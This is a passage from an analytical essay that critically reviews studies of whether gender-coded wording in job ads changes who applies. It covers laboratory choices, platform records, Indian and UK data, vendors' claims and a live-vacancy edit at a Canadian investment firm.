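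The researchers also asked participants whether they associated each skill with men, women or both. Women who saw a skill as male favored the neutral description over the skill's name by 28 points, compared with 41 points among women who associated the skill with both sexes. If the stereotype were what put women off, the first group should have had the stronger preference. Men who saw the skill as male favored the description by only 6 points, so women and men did differ in this group. The difference arose because the men's preference was weaker than usual, while the women's was no stronger.

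An additional test casts doubt on the size of all these effects. For about a tenth of the sample, the researchers added a sentence to the shorter ad in each pair: "We are looking for human talent to be part of our team." Adding this sentence changed many choices, even though it contains no useful information for job seekers.

| Pair of ads | Ad that received the extra sentence | Chosen without the sentence | Chosen with it |
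|---|---|---|---|
| Skill named or described | Skill named | 27% | 55% |
| Skill named or left out | Skill left out | 32% | 72% |
| Masculine ending only or both endings | Masculine ending only | 36% | 78% |
| Without or with a diversity statement | Without the statement | 24% | 35% |

The sentence made the masculine-coded ad slightly more popular than the neutral description. It also made the ad without any skill the clear favorite, so wanting to know about the skill can't have been the main reason participants rejected that ad without the sentence. The researchers conclude that people value additional information, but this sentence contains hardly any. A simpler explanation is that many participants saw two nearly identical ads of a line or two and picked the one that looked fuller.

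The diversity statement held up best. Even when the ad without it had the extra sentence, only 26 percent of women chose that ad. The statement was still longer than the extra sentence, so length may have helped. But length can't explain why the statement and the double endings appealed more to women than to men. Those differences are better evidence of a response to gender than the 40-point gain from describing a skill.

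The replications can be classified as follows. "Partial success" means that the original pattern appeared for only some employers or readers, or only weakly.

| Replication | Original idea | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaucher and colleagues' further group | Women prefer feminine-coded ads | Direct, by the same team | Success |
| Seong and Parker | Women prefer feminine-coded ads | Direct, with an extension | Partial success: start-ups only |
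| Hentschel and colleagues | Coded words affect women through belonging | Conceptual | Success, for career programs |
| Tang and colleagues | Coded words affect decisions to apply | Conceptual | Partial success: small effect |
| *What Job Would You Apply To?* | Masculine-coded words put women off | Conceptual | Partial success: neutral descriptions attracted men equally, and omitting the skill attracted neither sex |
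| Rosenberger and Claypool | Male-only pronouns and terms put women off | Direct | Success, but not a test of coded words |

### From stated interest to applications

The 40-point gain is the difference between the shares of people who chose each of two competing ads. If 70 people choose one ad and 30 choose the other, the gap is 40 points, although only 20 people have moved from an even split. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 40 more women in every hundred will apply. The working paper calls these choices "revealed preferences", a term economists normally use for what people do when something is at stake. The published abstract of *What Job Would You Apply To?* uses the more accurate term "stated interest".

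Making people choose also turns weak preferences into large effects. Suppose 1,000 women see an ad for an operations supervisor. Thirty would apply whatever the wording, and 960 wouldn't apply because the job is too far away, pays too little or isn't their kind of work. The remaining ten would apply only if the ad described the skill in neutral terms. Rewording the ad raises applications from 30 to 40, or from 3 to 4 percent of the women who see it.

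Now suppose the same 1,000 women have to choose between the two versions. The ten whose decision to apply depends on the wording choose the neutral one. The wording would never change what the other 990 do, but two-thirds of them find the neutral version slightly nicer and choose it. In total, 670 women choose the neutral version and 330 choose the other. The same preferences therefore produce a 34-point gap when women have to choose between the ads, but the edit raises the application rate by only one point.

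Showing two ads side by side also draws attention to the wording, especially as neither ad mentioned pay or type of contract. Leaving these out is a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, but it removes much of what job seekers consider. Outside the experiment, they rarely see two versions of the same ad, and they can apply for two jobs if both appeal to them.

Ratings avoid the forced choice but have a similar weakness. The women in Gaucher and colleagues' second experiment were, on average, lukewarm about both versions of the jobs, rating them 4.16 and 4.50 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. A difference of a third of a point changes whether someone applies only if she was already close to applying.

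Results from real ads show that stated interest can differ greatly from behavior. In the paired choices, masculine and feminine endings gained 43 points among women. But when Del Carpio and Fujiwara put gender-neutral Spanish into real ads, it attracted more women only if few of the other ads the women viewed used it. Castilla and Rho's *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* includes the main randomized experiment on gender-coded words in real postings. The edits did not attract more women, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*.

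## Records from large job platforms

Job platforms record how people respond to real ads, and their records cover far more people than any laboratory study. But in ordinary records, the wording was not randomly assigned. Employers write differently for different jobs, and women and men apply for different jobs, so an ad's wording can predict who applies even if it doesn't affect anyone's decision to apply.

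### How a job can make its wording look effective

Statisticians call this problem confounding. A third factor, here the job, influences both the wording and who applies, which makes it look as if one causes the other.

Suppose a hypothetical platform has 100 ads for electricians and 100 for bookkeepers, and each ad gets 50 applications. Women send 10 percent of the applications for the electrician jobs and 80 percent for the bookkeeper jobs, regardless of how the ads are worded. Employers use masculine-coded words in 80 of the electrician ads and 20 of the bookkeeper ads.

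| | Ads with masculine-coded words | Ads without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | 80 ads, 10% women | 20 ads, 10% women |
| Bookkeeper | 20 ads, 80% women | 80 ads, 80% women |
| Both together | 100 ads, 24% women | 100 ads, 66% women |

In the bottom row, the female share is 42 points higher for ads without masculine-coded words, but deleting those words from every ad would not change any applications. With a more even split, in which 55 electrician ads and 45 bookkeeper ads used masculine-coded words, the pooled gap would still be 7 points.

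Comparing ads within each occupation solves the problem in this example, but jobs within a real occupation vary more. Some electricians work nights on building sites, and others work regular hours in a hospital. If building firms also tend to use the word "driven", a comparison among electricians has the same flaw.

Platforms also decide who sees which ad, which can make their records harder to interpret. The economist Peter Kuhn and his co-authors tested job platforms' recommendations and found that the jobs shown to women had 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female content than those shown to men, mainly because the matching algorithms used workers' declared gender. On such a platform, women might answer feminine-worded ads more often simply because they see more of them.

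Confounding can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. If the employers who remove masculine-coded words are mostly those who struggle to recruit women, their edited ads may draw fewer women than average, even if the edits help.

### Inquiries from 485,000 job seekers

Emilio Castilla of MIT and Hye Jin Rho of Michigan State University combined platform records with an experiment. Their first study used two years of data from a North American recruiting platform. It covered nearly 300,000 postings and more than 485,000 job seekers, who sent recruiters over 590,000 inquiries, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. A program inferred each job seeker's gender from their first name. Some of these inferences must be wrong, and the errors would make any difference between women and men look smaller, but not by much. If the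 program misclassified one person in ten in each group, the measured difference would shrink by a fifth.

Castilla and Rho scored the ads with word embeddings. An embedding program reads a huge amount of text and turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The list can be drawn as an arrow, and the program judges how alike two words are by the angle between their arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

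similarity of *w* and *v* = (*w* · *v*) / (length of *w* × length of *v*)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers per word, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "supportive" is (1, 3), "assertive" is (3, −1) and "helpful" is (2, 3). The similarity of "helpful" to "supportive" is 11 divided by 11.4, or 0.96, and its similarity to "assertive" is 0.26. The program can therefore treat "helpful" as feminine even if no word list includes it.

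This method overcomes one weakness of word-counting checkers, which miss any word not on their lists. It may also make confounding worse. A word like "patients" often appears near "caring", so a nursing ad could score as feminine because of the duties it describes.

Each ad received a single femininity score. When the score was one standard deviation higher (0.005 on the researchers' scale), the probability that a woman inquired about the job, compared with a man, was 0.3 percent higher. This could be a relative increase, which would turn 1,000 inquiries from women into 1,003, or an increase of 0.3 percentage points, which would mean that three more of every 1,000 inquiries came from women. The platform's postings drew about two inquiries each, so an employer would have to make about 500 ads more feminine by one standard deviation to gain at most three inquiries from women. Rewriting the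 ads drastically enough to raise each score by three standard deviations would gain about nine, if the effect grows in proportion.

The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as large. But with this much data, even a small difference can be significant. If 590,000 inquiries were split equally between more and less feminine ads, a gap of about a quarter of a percentage point in the female share would pass the usual test.

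The analysis controlled for other factors, but it could do so only for measured differences between jobs. If the unmeasured differences work as they do in the electrician example, even the 0.3 percent figure is too high. The recruiter's gender also made almost no difference. MIT Sloan reports that when a woman posts the job, the probability of an inquiry "barely increases" for women relative to men.

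### One job in three wordings

For their second study, Castilla and Rho recruited about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After completing a survey, participants could click a link to details of a part-time job helping on a research project, and about 1,500 did. The researchers randomly assigned each of these people one version of the ad after they clicked.

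The feminine version used words such as "supportive", "interpersonal" and "sensitive", and the masculine version used words such as "assertive", "analytical" and "outspoken". A neutral version, which Gaucher and colleagues' experiments lacked, used neither kind of word. The researchers also varied the recruiter, who was "John", "Jennifer" or unnamed. This gave nine combinations of wording and recruiter, and roughly 167 people read each one.

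Overall, women showed more interest in the job than men, but neither the wording nor the recruiter had a statistically significant effect on how likely women were to apply. The job was always the same and each person read a randomly assigned version, so confounding can't explain this result.

The experiment was too small to settle the question alone. If half of the 1,500 readers were women, about 250 women read each wording. If half of those women applied, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points between two wordings. It could easily have missed a difference of 5 points, which many employers would welcome.

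The platform study had the opposite strengths. It could detect tiny differences but couldn't separate the effect of wording from the effects of everything else about a job. Both studies could have missed a large effect only if confounding had hidden it in the platform study and chance had hidden it in the other. That is possible but unlikely, so the two studies together are the best evidence from job platforms on gender-coded words.

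Neither study measures ordinary applications. The abstract of *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* describes the outcome as "preapplication behavior". Wording could in principle affect which inquirers go on to apply, although people put off by the wording would probably not have inquired.

The Mechanical Turk participants differ from most job seekers. They were already doing paid tasks online, and a part-time research job fits that routine better than a move to a new company would. Women were also more interested in the job than men from the start, so it was a poor test of whether masculine-coded words keep women out of male-dominated work. Everyone saw the wording only after clicking, so the experiment left out people with little interest in the job. This is fairly realistic, since people on job sites also usually choose an ad by its title before reading it.

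Castilla and Rho called their results "unexpected". Castilla suggests that job seekers already know something about employers from sites such as Glassdoor, where employees review their workplaces. This fits the signaling explanation, because someone who has read many reviews of a company has little more to learn about it from the wording of its job ads.

### Six million applications in India

Castilla and Rho started from words that earlier researchers had linked to gender stereotypes. Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique (2025), in *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior*, used employers' explicit preferences for women or men instead. They analyzed 157,888 ads on an Indian job portal and the 6.45 million applications those ads received. About 8 percent of the ads stated such a preference.

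The researchers trained a program to predict from an ad's text which preference, if any, the employer had stated. They then used it to score every ad, including those that stated no preference. By this definition, a word is gendered if employers tend to use it when they ask for one sex, whether or not it fits a stereotype about personality.

#### The pay gap in applications

In the study's best-known finding, women applied for jobs that advertised about 3.5 percent less pay than the jobs comparable men applied for, and gendered language accounted for up to 17 percent of that gap. To calculate this, the researchers first gave some women's applications more weight than others, so that the women matched the men in education, age and home state, and used the remaining pay gap as their baseline. They then adjusted the weights so that women's applications also matched men's in the kinds of ads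 they answered, and measured how much the gap shrank.

Matching on occupation and location removed 45 percent of the gap. Also matching on open requests for women or men removed another 7 percent of the gap, and adding the gendered text to the matching raised that 7 percent to 17 percent. If men applied for jobs paying 20,000 rupees a month on average, comparable women would apply for jobs paying about 700 rupees less, and the requests and text together would account for about 120 rupees of that difference.

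The researchers point out that even this modest share is not an estimate of cause and effect. They didn't know, for example, who was married or had children. A mother might choose a job with regular hours and lower pay, and the ad's text would predict her choice without having influenced it.

#### What the gendered words describe

Many of the predictive words describe the job itself. The working paper *Words Matter* (2022) gives the example of two ads titled "business development executive". The text scores as female when it mentions working from home or restarting a career, and as male when it mentions travel or night shifts. An editor who replaced "night shift" with a gentler term would misdescribe the job.

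| Kind of word | Typical of ads that ask for women | Typical of ads that ask for men |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | makeup, ledger, MS Office | MySQL, machine learning, audit |
| Social skills | communication, coordination | negotiating, supervising |
| Personality | pleasant, careful, confident | energetic, enthusiastic, creative |
| Hours and place | work from home | night shifts, travel, relocation |

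The personality words are the closest to the lists that checkers use, but the match is poor. Indian employers tend to write "confident" when they want women and "enthusiastic" when they want men, while Gender Decoder codes the two words the opposite way. A company that applied the usual English list to its Indian ads would be correcting for associations that local employers don't seem to share.

The researchers then looked for words associated with a higher female share of applicants, using only ads with no stated gender preference and comparing jobs in the same occupation and state. For each kind of word, they checked whether the words employers used when asking for women were also the ones associated with a higher female share. The correlation was 0.50 for hours and place, 0.23 for technical skills, 0.03 for social skills and −0.12 for personality, where 1 is perfect agreement.

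Employers' stereotypes matched applicants' behavior when the words described hours or technical work, but not when they described character. "Punctual", "smile" and "pleasant" strongly predicted that an employer wanted a woman, yet they went with a lower female share of applicants. Words about determination and initiative went with a higher female share, although most lists of gender-coded words would class them as agentic and therefore masculine.

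The largest reported differences concerned working conditions. The female share of applicants was 10 percentage points lower for ads with words about night shifts and 5 points lower for ads with words about travel. Both figures are correlations, and some of the strongest associations among thousands of words will be due to chance. An advantage of the Indian data over many platform records is that the portal's algorithms are very unlikely to have determined which ads women saw, because only about 0.5 percent of job seekers paid for personalized recommendations.

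Within the same occupation and state, openly asking for a woman was associated with a female share of applicants about 15.5 percentage points higher and with five to eight fewer applications. An average ad drew about 41 applications, roughly 13 of them from women. By these figures, a similar ad that asked for a woman would draw around 16 women and 18 men, so most of the rise in the female share comes from having about ten fewer male applicants.

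### Workforces behind 28.6 million UK ads

*Language in job advertisements* (2024) covers by far the most ads, but it measures the percentage of women in the workforce and has no data on applicants. The researchers divided the UK labor market into 189 combinations of industry and occupation, such as skilled trades in construction, where 1 percent of workers are women, and care and service jobs in health and social work, where 83 percent are. They calculated these percentages from a government survey with 782,189 working respondents and compared them with the language of ads posted between 2018 and 2023.

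The researchers measured six kinds of language: pronouns and nouns that name a gender, trait words such as "caring" and "confident", descriptions of work roles, terms about family life, equality policies and inclusive culture. Their program calculated the cosine similarity between each word in an ad and the words on a list, largely ignored values below 0.7 and added up the rest. It then subtracted the masculine total from the feminine one and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100. The lists again differ from those in common use. "Motivated" is coded as masculine here, so the synonym that helped make the Harbor Ovens ad neutral in Gender Decoder would still make its score more masculine.

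#### Using the length of an ad as an instrument

A simple comparison would not show whether the wording affects who holds the jobs or the reverse. The researchers tried to separate the two with an instrumental variable, which shifts the wording but has no other connection with who holds the jobs. They used the number of words in each ad and its square, though choosing at random which ads to rewrite would have been ideal.

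The researchers first predicted each ad's language score from its length, then used only this predicted part of the score to estimate the effect on the percentage of women. The result is valid only if length changes the language score, if it affects the workforce in no other way, and if nothing else influences both length and the workforce.

| Language in the ads | Change in women's share of the workforce, in points, for each point on the scale |
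|---|---|
| More feminine pronouns and nouns | −0.07 |
| More feminine trait words | −0.26 |
| More feminine work roles | −0.10 |
| More family-friendly terms | +0.31 |
| More about equality policies | +0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| More about inclusive culture | +0.07 |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that offering flexible hours helps attract women and that adding "caring" to an ad does not. Family-friendly terms such as "parental leave" mostly tell readers about the job's benefits.

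The estimates in the table may be unreliable for two reasons. A longer ad usually says more about pay, benefits and requirements, and any of these could affect who takes the job. The researchers also used length as the instrument for all six kinds of language. If longer ads contain more family-friendly terms as well as more trait words, length can affect the workforce in at least two ways, which breaks the second condition for both estimates.

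With one instrument, the estimated effect is the change in women's share that goes with a longer ad, divided by the change in the language score that goes with the same extra length. Suppose that ads with 100 extra words come from fields with 1 percentage point more women, and that these ads score 4 points higher on family-friendly terms and 5 points lower on feminine trait words. The method then gives +0.25 for family-friendly terms and −0.20 for feminine trait words. Both estimates come from the single fact that longer ads go with slightly more women, so they are not separate findings about language.

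The published figures look much like this. The statistical evidence is almost equally strong for all six kinds of language, with p-values between 0.026 and 0.052, as one would expect if the same fact explained all six results. The negative sign for feminine trait words may come from the word lists. The researchers added about 60 masculine entries to the older trait lists but only about 20 feminine ones, so a longer ad probably has more chances to score as masculine.

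In the supplement to *Language in job advertisements*, the researchers defend the instrument by noting that ad length is barely correlated with women's share of the workforce, at 0.063. But if the correlation were zero, the estimated effects would be close to zero too. They also report that the instrument passed a standard test of whether two instruments produce compatible results. Both instruments are versions of the same word count, so they could easily share a flaw that the test wouldn't detect. After a correction for testing several kinds of language, none of the six effects on women's share is significant at the 5 percent level.

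Even with a perfect instrument, the percentage of women in a workforce would be only an indirect measure of who applies. Most workers were hired years ago, some without answering an ad, and the percentage also depends on training, hiring and who quits. *In Study of DEI Language in Job Ads*, UMass Amherst's press release about the research, does not account for this when it claims that words like "caring" can deter women "from applying".

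The researchers also estimated how the workforce influences the ads, using the makeup of industries and occupations in 2001 and 2002 as the instrument. Ads in a field with 10 percentage points more women scored about 3 points more feminine on trait words. This pattern produces the false correlation in the electrician example, where the job determines both the wording and the applicants.

### What vendors' figures can show

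Vendors of writing tools often quote much larger effects than Castilla and Rho found. Ongig's *Gender Bias in Job Descriptions*, a sales page for software that flags coded words, claims that employers who remove these words get 29 percent more applications. It puts the increase from neutral language at 145 percent for jobs in which at least 60 percent of workers are men. It also claims that ads without coded words cost 41 percent less per application than ads with both masculine- and feminine-coded words.

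Ongig gives no study design for these figures, and its descriptions suggest that it compared different ads. An employer needs to know what happens when the same ad changes. In the electrician example, a vendor could use the pooled records to claim a large effect even though its product had none.

Ad length is an obvious confounder. Gaucher and colleagues found that about 1 percent of the words in ads for male-dominated jobs were masculine-coded. If each word independently had a 1 percent chance of being masculine-coded, about 60 percent of 50-word ads would contain no such words, compared with 1 percent of ads with 450 words, roughly the UK average. Ads with no coded words are therefore likely to be unusually short. A short ad may be for a delivery job that anyone can apply for in two minutes, while a long one may be for a senior engineering job, where employers pay far more per application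 whatever the wording.

Ongig's list of figures also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. Ongig says that using both kinds of coded words raises the cost per application by 70 percent, which is the same comparison as saying that neutral ads cost 41 percent less per application. If a neutral ad costs $10 per application, an ad with both kinds of coded words costs $17, and $10 is 41 percent less than $17.

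More applications in total wouldn't necessarily mean more from women. A blog post by Ongig about its 2022 review of 60,000 job descriptions reports a 13 percent increase in total applications and an increase of more than 20 percent in applications from women. The post describes the review as covering "predicted application rates", and predictions based on past ads carry over any confounding in those ads. Even if the figures were right, an ad that used to draw 40 women and 60 men would now draw about 48 women and 65 men, raising the female share only from 40 to 42 percent. The same post also mentions Castilla and Rho's finding that wording has little effect.

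Textio's more careful method compares each new ad with ads for similar jobs whose applicants' gender is known, then scores the new ad from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). This should remove the crudest confounding, such as that from comparing ads for electricians with ads for bookkeepers, but how much remains depends on how similar the jobs are. Records from a single employer, like those He and Kang analyzed, have the same limitation because they rule out differences between companies but not between jobs.

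A score can also accurately predict who applies and still be useless as a guide to editing. On the imaginary platform, an analyst who knew only whether an ad had masculine-coded words would predict that women send 24 percent of the applications for ads with those words and 66 percent for the rest. Those predictions would be right on average. If an electrical firm deleted the words from its ad, the prediction would rise from 24 to 66 percent, but women would still send 10 percent of the applications.

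Platforms and vendors could avoid this problem by changing randomly chosen ads and counting who applies. Gorny and colleagues ran a field experiment like this on a major German platform, but they tested gender-fair job titles rather than gender-coded words.

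## Rewording a live vacancy at an investment firm

*Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity* (He and Kang, 2025) provides the main evidence that removing masculine-coded words changes who applies for a real job. A large Canadian investment firm let He and Kang rewrite an ad that it reposted about once a month, and the female share of applicants then rose by about four percentage points. But the firm switched to the new ad only once, for a single job, so something else may have caused the rise. This test is one of the paper's four parts, which together cover 37,920 people.

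| Part | People | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot survey | 793 | Asked how masculine wording in job ads would affect them |
| Company records | 32,834 applicants | Compared the wording of 576 ads with who applied |
| Live vacancy | 3,503 applicants | Compared applicants before and after an edit |
| Laboratory experiment | 790 | Randomly showed people the firm's old or new ad |

### The survey and the company records

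The pilot survey showed people examples of masculine-coded words and asked for their reactions. More than half of the women said such words would make them less likely to apply, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Removing Words With Gender Bias in Job Ads*, which describes a 2022 version of the work. About a third of the men also reacted badly, especially those who placed little importance on being a man. Some said they lacked the traits the ad asked for. The survey shows that people object to these words when someone points them out, but job seekers reading an ad on their own may not notice them.

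The company records come from a large public company in Canada, which posted the 576 ads between September 2015 and January 2017. The researchers scored the ads with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that calculates the percentage of words in a text that appear on a given list. Women made up 41 percent of applicants for ads with less masculine language than average and 34 percent for the rest. The ads were for different jobs, so the seven-point gap could come from the jobs themselves.

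The researchers also used first names to look for differences among men. They gave each name a "male-typicality" score, the proportion of people with that name who are men. Both men and women with more male-typical names tended to apply to ads with more masculine language. A separate check with more than 700 people gave some support for using names this way. The program's guess at a person's gender matched their own answer more than 90 percent of the time, and men with more male-typical names tended to say that being a man was more important to them.

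### What the firm changed in the ad

The investment firm was hiring for an entry-level job that leads to more senior posts and has historically attracted mostly men. In January 2019 the firm replaced its usual ad with the researchers' version. The changes included these three:

| Original ad | Edited ad |
|---|---|
| "entrepreneurial spirit" | "willingness to pursue new and creative ideas" |
| "drive results" | "motivation to achieve results" |
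| "passion for capital markets" | "interest in capital markets" |

The researchers' word list included none of these three original phrases. They reworded "entrepreneurial" because people strongly associate it with men, and the other two because they resemble words on the list. An employer who used only the list would have left all three in the ad.

The rewording cut masculine-coded language from 1.52 to 0.6 percent of the text, which in a 500-word ad would be a drop from about eight words to three. Feminine-coded language rose from 0.61 to 0.89 percent, or one or two more words in an ad of that length. Swapping masculine-coded words for neutral ones of similar length wouldn't cause this rise, so either the new ad was about a third shorter or the edit also added a little feminine-coded language.

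The firm's HR staff checked that the substance of the ad was unchanged. They could confirm that the job's duties and terms were the same, but the new ad sounds less demanding. A student who finds capital markets interesting but wouldn't claim a passion for them fits the new description but not the old one. Someone who has never started a business or a project might hesitate over "entrepreneurial spirit" but can claim to be willing to pursue new ideas. People may have applied because they felt better qualified, regardless of any gender associations the words had for them.

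UCLA Anderson Review reports that the firm received more applications from both women and men after the edit. An ad that sounds less demanding could attract more applicants of both genders, and the female share would also rise if women had been more reluctant than men to claim a passion for finance. He and Kang instead attribute the increase to people who identify less with masculinity. This test can't distinguish between the explanations, because the edit changed both the gender coding and the apparent requirements.

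### How certain the four-point rise is

The firm didn't ask applicants for their gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. They counted 2,288 men and 675 women and couldn't classify the other 540, about 15 percent. Leaving them out is unlikely to have created the result, because the female share among them would have had to fall by about 22 points to cancel a four-point rise among everyone else. As with the platform records, wrong guesses about gender would usually make a real change look smaller.

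Kang and He describe the rise as "approximately four per cent", but they almost certainly mean percentage points. A relative increase of 4 percent would raise the female share only from about 21.5 to 22.4 percent, which is far too small a change to detect with this many applicants.

The standard error gives a sense of how far chance could have moved the estimate. It depends on how many people applied before and after the edit. The 2022 version of the work had 22 months of data for the old ad and 10 for the new one. If applications arrived at a steady rate, about 2,037 of the 2,963 classified applicants saw the old ad and 926 saw the new one. A four-point rise would then take the female share from about 21.5 to 25.5 percent, and the standard error of the difference is:

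√(0.215 × 0.785 / 2,037 + 0.255 × 0.745 / 926) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. Applications increased after the edit, so half of the applicants may have seen the new ad, in which case the standard error is 1.5 points. The rise is statistically significant on either assumption. At the new share, the 926 later applicants would include about 37 more women than at the old share.

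#### Why months may be the proper unit

That calculation treats applicants as independent, as if the firm had randomly chosen which ad each person saw. But everyone who applied in the same month saw the same ad and was exposed to the same outside influences. For example, a careers fair at a university with many women in its finance program could raise the female share for a whole month. The 926 later applicants would then be weaker evidence than 926 independent applicants, because many would have applied for the same reason.

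A more cautious method treats each month's female share as one observation. If *s* is the standard deviation of the monthly shares, the standard error of the difference is *s* × √(1/22 + 1/10), or 0.38*s*. With about 93 classified applicants a month, chance alone gives the monthly share a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, and any real differences between months add to this.

| Standard deviation of real differences between months | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the rise |
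|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 points | 0.6 to 7.4 points |
| 3 points | 2.0 points | −0.1 to 8.1 points |
| 5 points | 2.5 points | −1.2 to 9.2 points |

Ordinary differences between months would therefore be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Four points would still be the best estimate, but the data would also be compatible with no change. If neighboring months were similar, for example because the same recruiter handled them, the uncertainty would be greater.

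#### What else could have changed in January 2019

Even a precise comparison between the two periods wouldn't show that the edit caused the difference. The firm might have hired a new campus recruiter that January or started advertising on another website, or a rival might have cut back its graduate program. Any of these could have brought in more applicants and changed the mix of women and men. The researchers had no similar job with an unedited ad for comparison.

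A gradual trend could also explain part of the increase. The midpoints of the periods before and after the edit are about two years apart, so if the female share had been rising by one point a year for other reasons, that would account for about two of the four points. But the researchers report that the increase was immediate, which is hard to explain by a slow trend. It also lasted for the ten months until the data ended, so it wasn't just the effect of one unusual month.

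The time of year could also affect the results. The data for the new ad cover January to October, while the data for the old ad start in September 2015 and so include November and December. Employers often recruit for entry-level finance jobs around the academic year. If fewer women apply in those two months, the edit would look more effective than it was. Comparing the same months in different years would avoid this problem.

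The firm could have avoided most of these problems by choosing at random each month which version to post. But if the real differences between months had a standard deviation of 3 points, it would have needed about 55 monthly postings for an 80 percent chance of detecting a four-point effect. An employer with many similar vacancies could run the test much faster by editing half of them.

### The same ads in the laboratory

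The laboratory experiment removes the doubt about timing because the researchers randomly assigned people to read the old or new ad, with an invented company name. Participants rated the job's appeal, how likely they were to apply and how well they would fit in. They also answered questions such as whether being a woman or a man was an important reflection of who they were. The researchers focused on people who had worked in male-dominated industries, to match the firm's field.

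Changing only a few words in the ad made readers think the company's ideal candidate was less masculine, but no more feminine. Whether the edit also made the job more attractive depended on both the reader's gender and how strongly they identified with that gender.

| Readers | Effect of the edited ad |
|---|---|
| Women who identify strongly as women | Job more appealing, and they were more likely to say they would apply |
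| Women who identify weakly as women | No significant difference |
| Men who identify strongly as men | No significant difference in appeal |
| Men who identify weakly as men | Job more appealing, partly because they expected to fit in better |

Strongly identified women and weakly identified men are the groups that should respond if the belonging explanation is right. A woman who rarely thinks of herself in terms of gender may read "passion for capital markets" as a statement about finance, not as a sign that she would be out of place. This pattern is the best evidence in the paper for the belonging explanation. It is harder to explain by the new ad's less demanding tone, because that should appeal to men and women regardless of identification. Perhaps strongly identified women and weakly identified men are also less confident about their qualifications, but that would need its own evidence.

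The pattern is less certain than it looks in the table. When the 772 women and men are divided by gender, identification and ad, the eight groups average fewer than 100 people each, and they are smaller still when the analysis focuses on male-dominated industries. In the 2022 version, which had nearly 700 participants, women said they were more likely to apply after reading the edited ad whether their identification was low, average or high. In the published version, this was true only of strongly identified women. Both versions support some effect on women, but they differ on which women were affected, and both measured stated interest rather than actual applications.

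#### Men with less male-typical names

At the investment firm, the increase in male applicants came mainly from men with less male-typical names. The researchers interpret this as the same effect they found in the laboratory, where removing the masculine-coded words attracted men who identify less strongly as men. The two findings are consistent, but a name is a rough guide to identity because parents choose it before they can know how masculine their son will feel.

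The program may also have counted some women as men. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain name are men, and the program counts everyone with that name as a man. Since men apply for this job more often, 100 applicants with that name might include 85 men and 15 women. If the edit raised women's applications by a quarter and had no effect on men's, the program would count about 104 men with that name instead of 100. For a name that is almost always male, the count would hardly change. This error could therefore produce an apparent increase among men with less typically male names, though only a small one.

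Names also reflect where families come from. Many Sikh families give the name Harpreet to both sons and daughters. If the firm had started recruiting at a university with more Sikh students, it might have attracted more men with less male-typical names, regardless of how masculine those men felt. The laboratory result doesn't have this problem because the researchers asked people directly about their identification.

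### How other psychologists received the findings

The journal that published the paper also ran a commentary by Cheryan and Muragishi, psychologists at the University of Washington. They praise the researchers for testing a live ad and for showing that masculine wording can put off some men too. They treat the change in applications as an effect of the edit and don't discuss what else might have happened at the firm in January 2019.

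Cheryan and Muragishi are mainly interested in what they call "masculine defaults", traits associated with men that an organization rewards or treats as standard. An employer can remove such a default or balance it by adding something associated with women. They conclude from the new results that employers don't need feminine wording to attract a broader pool of applicants, and they suggest balancing when attempts to remove a default have failed. Neither the test at the firm nor the one in the laboratory included a feminine version of the ad, so the results can't show which method works better.

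Kang and He prefer neutral wording partly because, like Gaucher and colleagues, they worry that feminine wording could backfire on women who don't seem feminine. The commentary adds that reactions to masculine wording may differ by race. Black and Asian American women, for instance, sometimes have more leeway than White American women to behave in stereotypically masculine ways. What people consider masculine also varies between cultures, so an edit that helped in Canada might have no effect elsewhere.

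The commentators also hope a new ad could start a wider change if the people it attracts join the firm and make its culture less masculine. The live vacancy provides no evidence on this yet, because the researchers counted applicants, not hires. Out of every 100 applicants, about 22 would be women at the old share and about 26 at the new one. If the firm hired women and men at the same rate, about four more of every 100 hires would be women.

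### Whether the result contradicts the platform evidence

Castilla and Rho reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their platform records and randomized experiment. MIT Sloan quotes them as saying that wording and the recruiter's gender "have no effects that matter in practice". Their studies differ from the live-vacancy test in several ways.

| | Live vacancy | Platform records | Randomized experiment |
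|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One finance job with mostly male applicants | Nearly 300,000 postings | A part-time research job that interested women more than men |
| Wording | A few masculine-coded words replaced | Existing differences between ads | Masculine, feminine and neutral versions |
| Outcome | Applications | Inquiries to recruiters | Applying, among people who had opened the ad |
| Design | Before and after one edit | Comparison of different ads | Random assignment |
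| Result for women | Share up about 4 points | Probability of inquiring up 0.3 percent for a one-standard-deviation change | No significant effect |

The rise from 21.5 to 25.5 percent is an increase from about 27 women per 100 men to about 34, or a quarter more. The result at the investment firm can't be typical. If replacing a few words had that effect on most jobs, the platform records should show much larger differences between ads, unless confounding hid nearly all of them.

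The strength of the wording doesn't explain the difference, because the masculine and feminine versions in the randomized experiment probably differed more from each other than the firm's old and new ads did. If half of the women who read the masculine version had applied, an increase of a quarter would have raised the share to about 62 percent. The experiment was just large enough to have a good chance of detecting a change of that size, but it found no significant effect.

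The type of job more plausibly explains the difference, since the research job appealed to women from the start. At an investment firm, a word like "assertive" could confirm a suspicion that the job is meant for men. If so, both results are right, and removing gender-coded words helps only where the job already has a masculine image. But this explanation rests on one finance job and one research job, which also differ in pay, hours and the kind of people who saw the ad.

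The difference between inquiries and applications probably matters less, because people put off by an ad would usually give up before inquiring.

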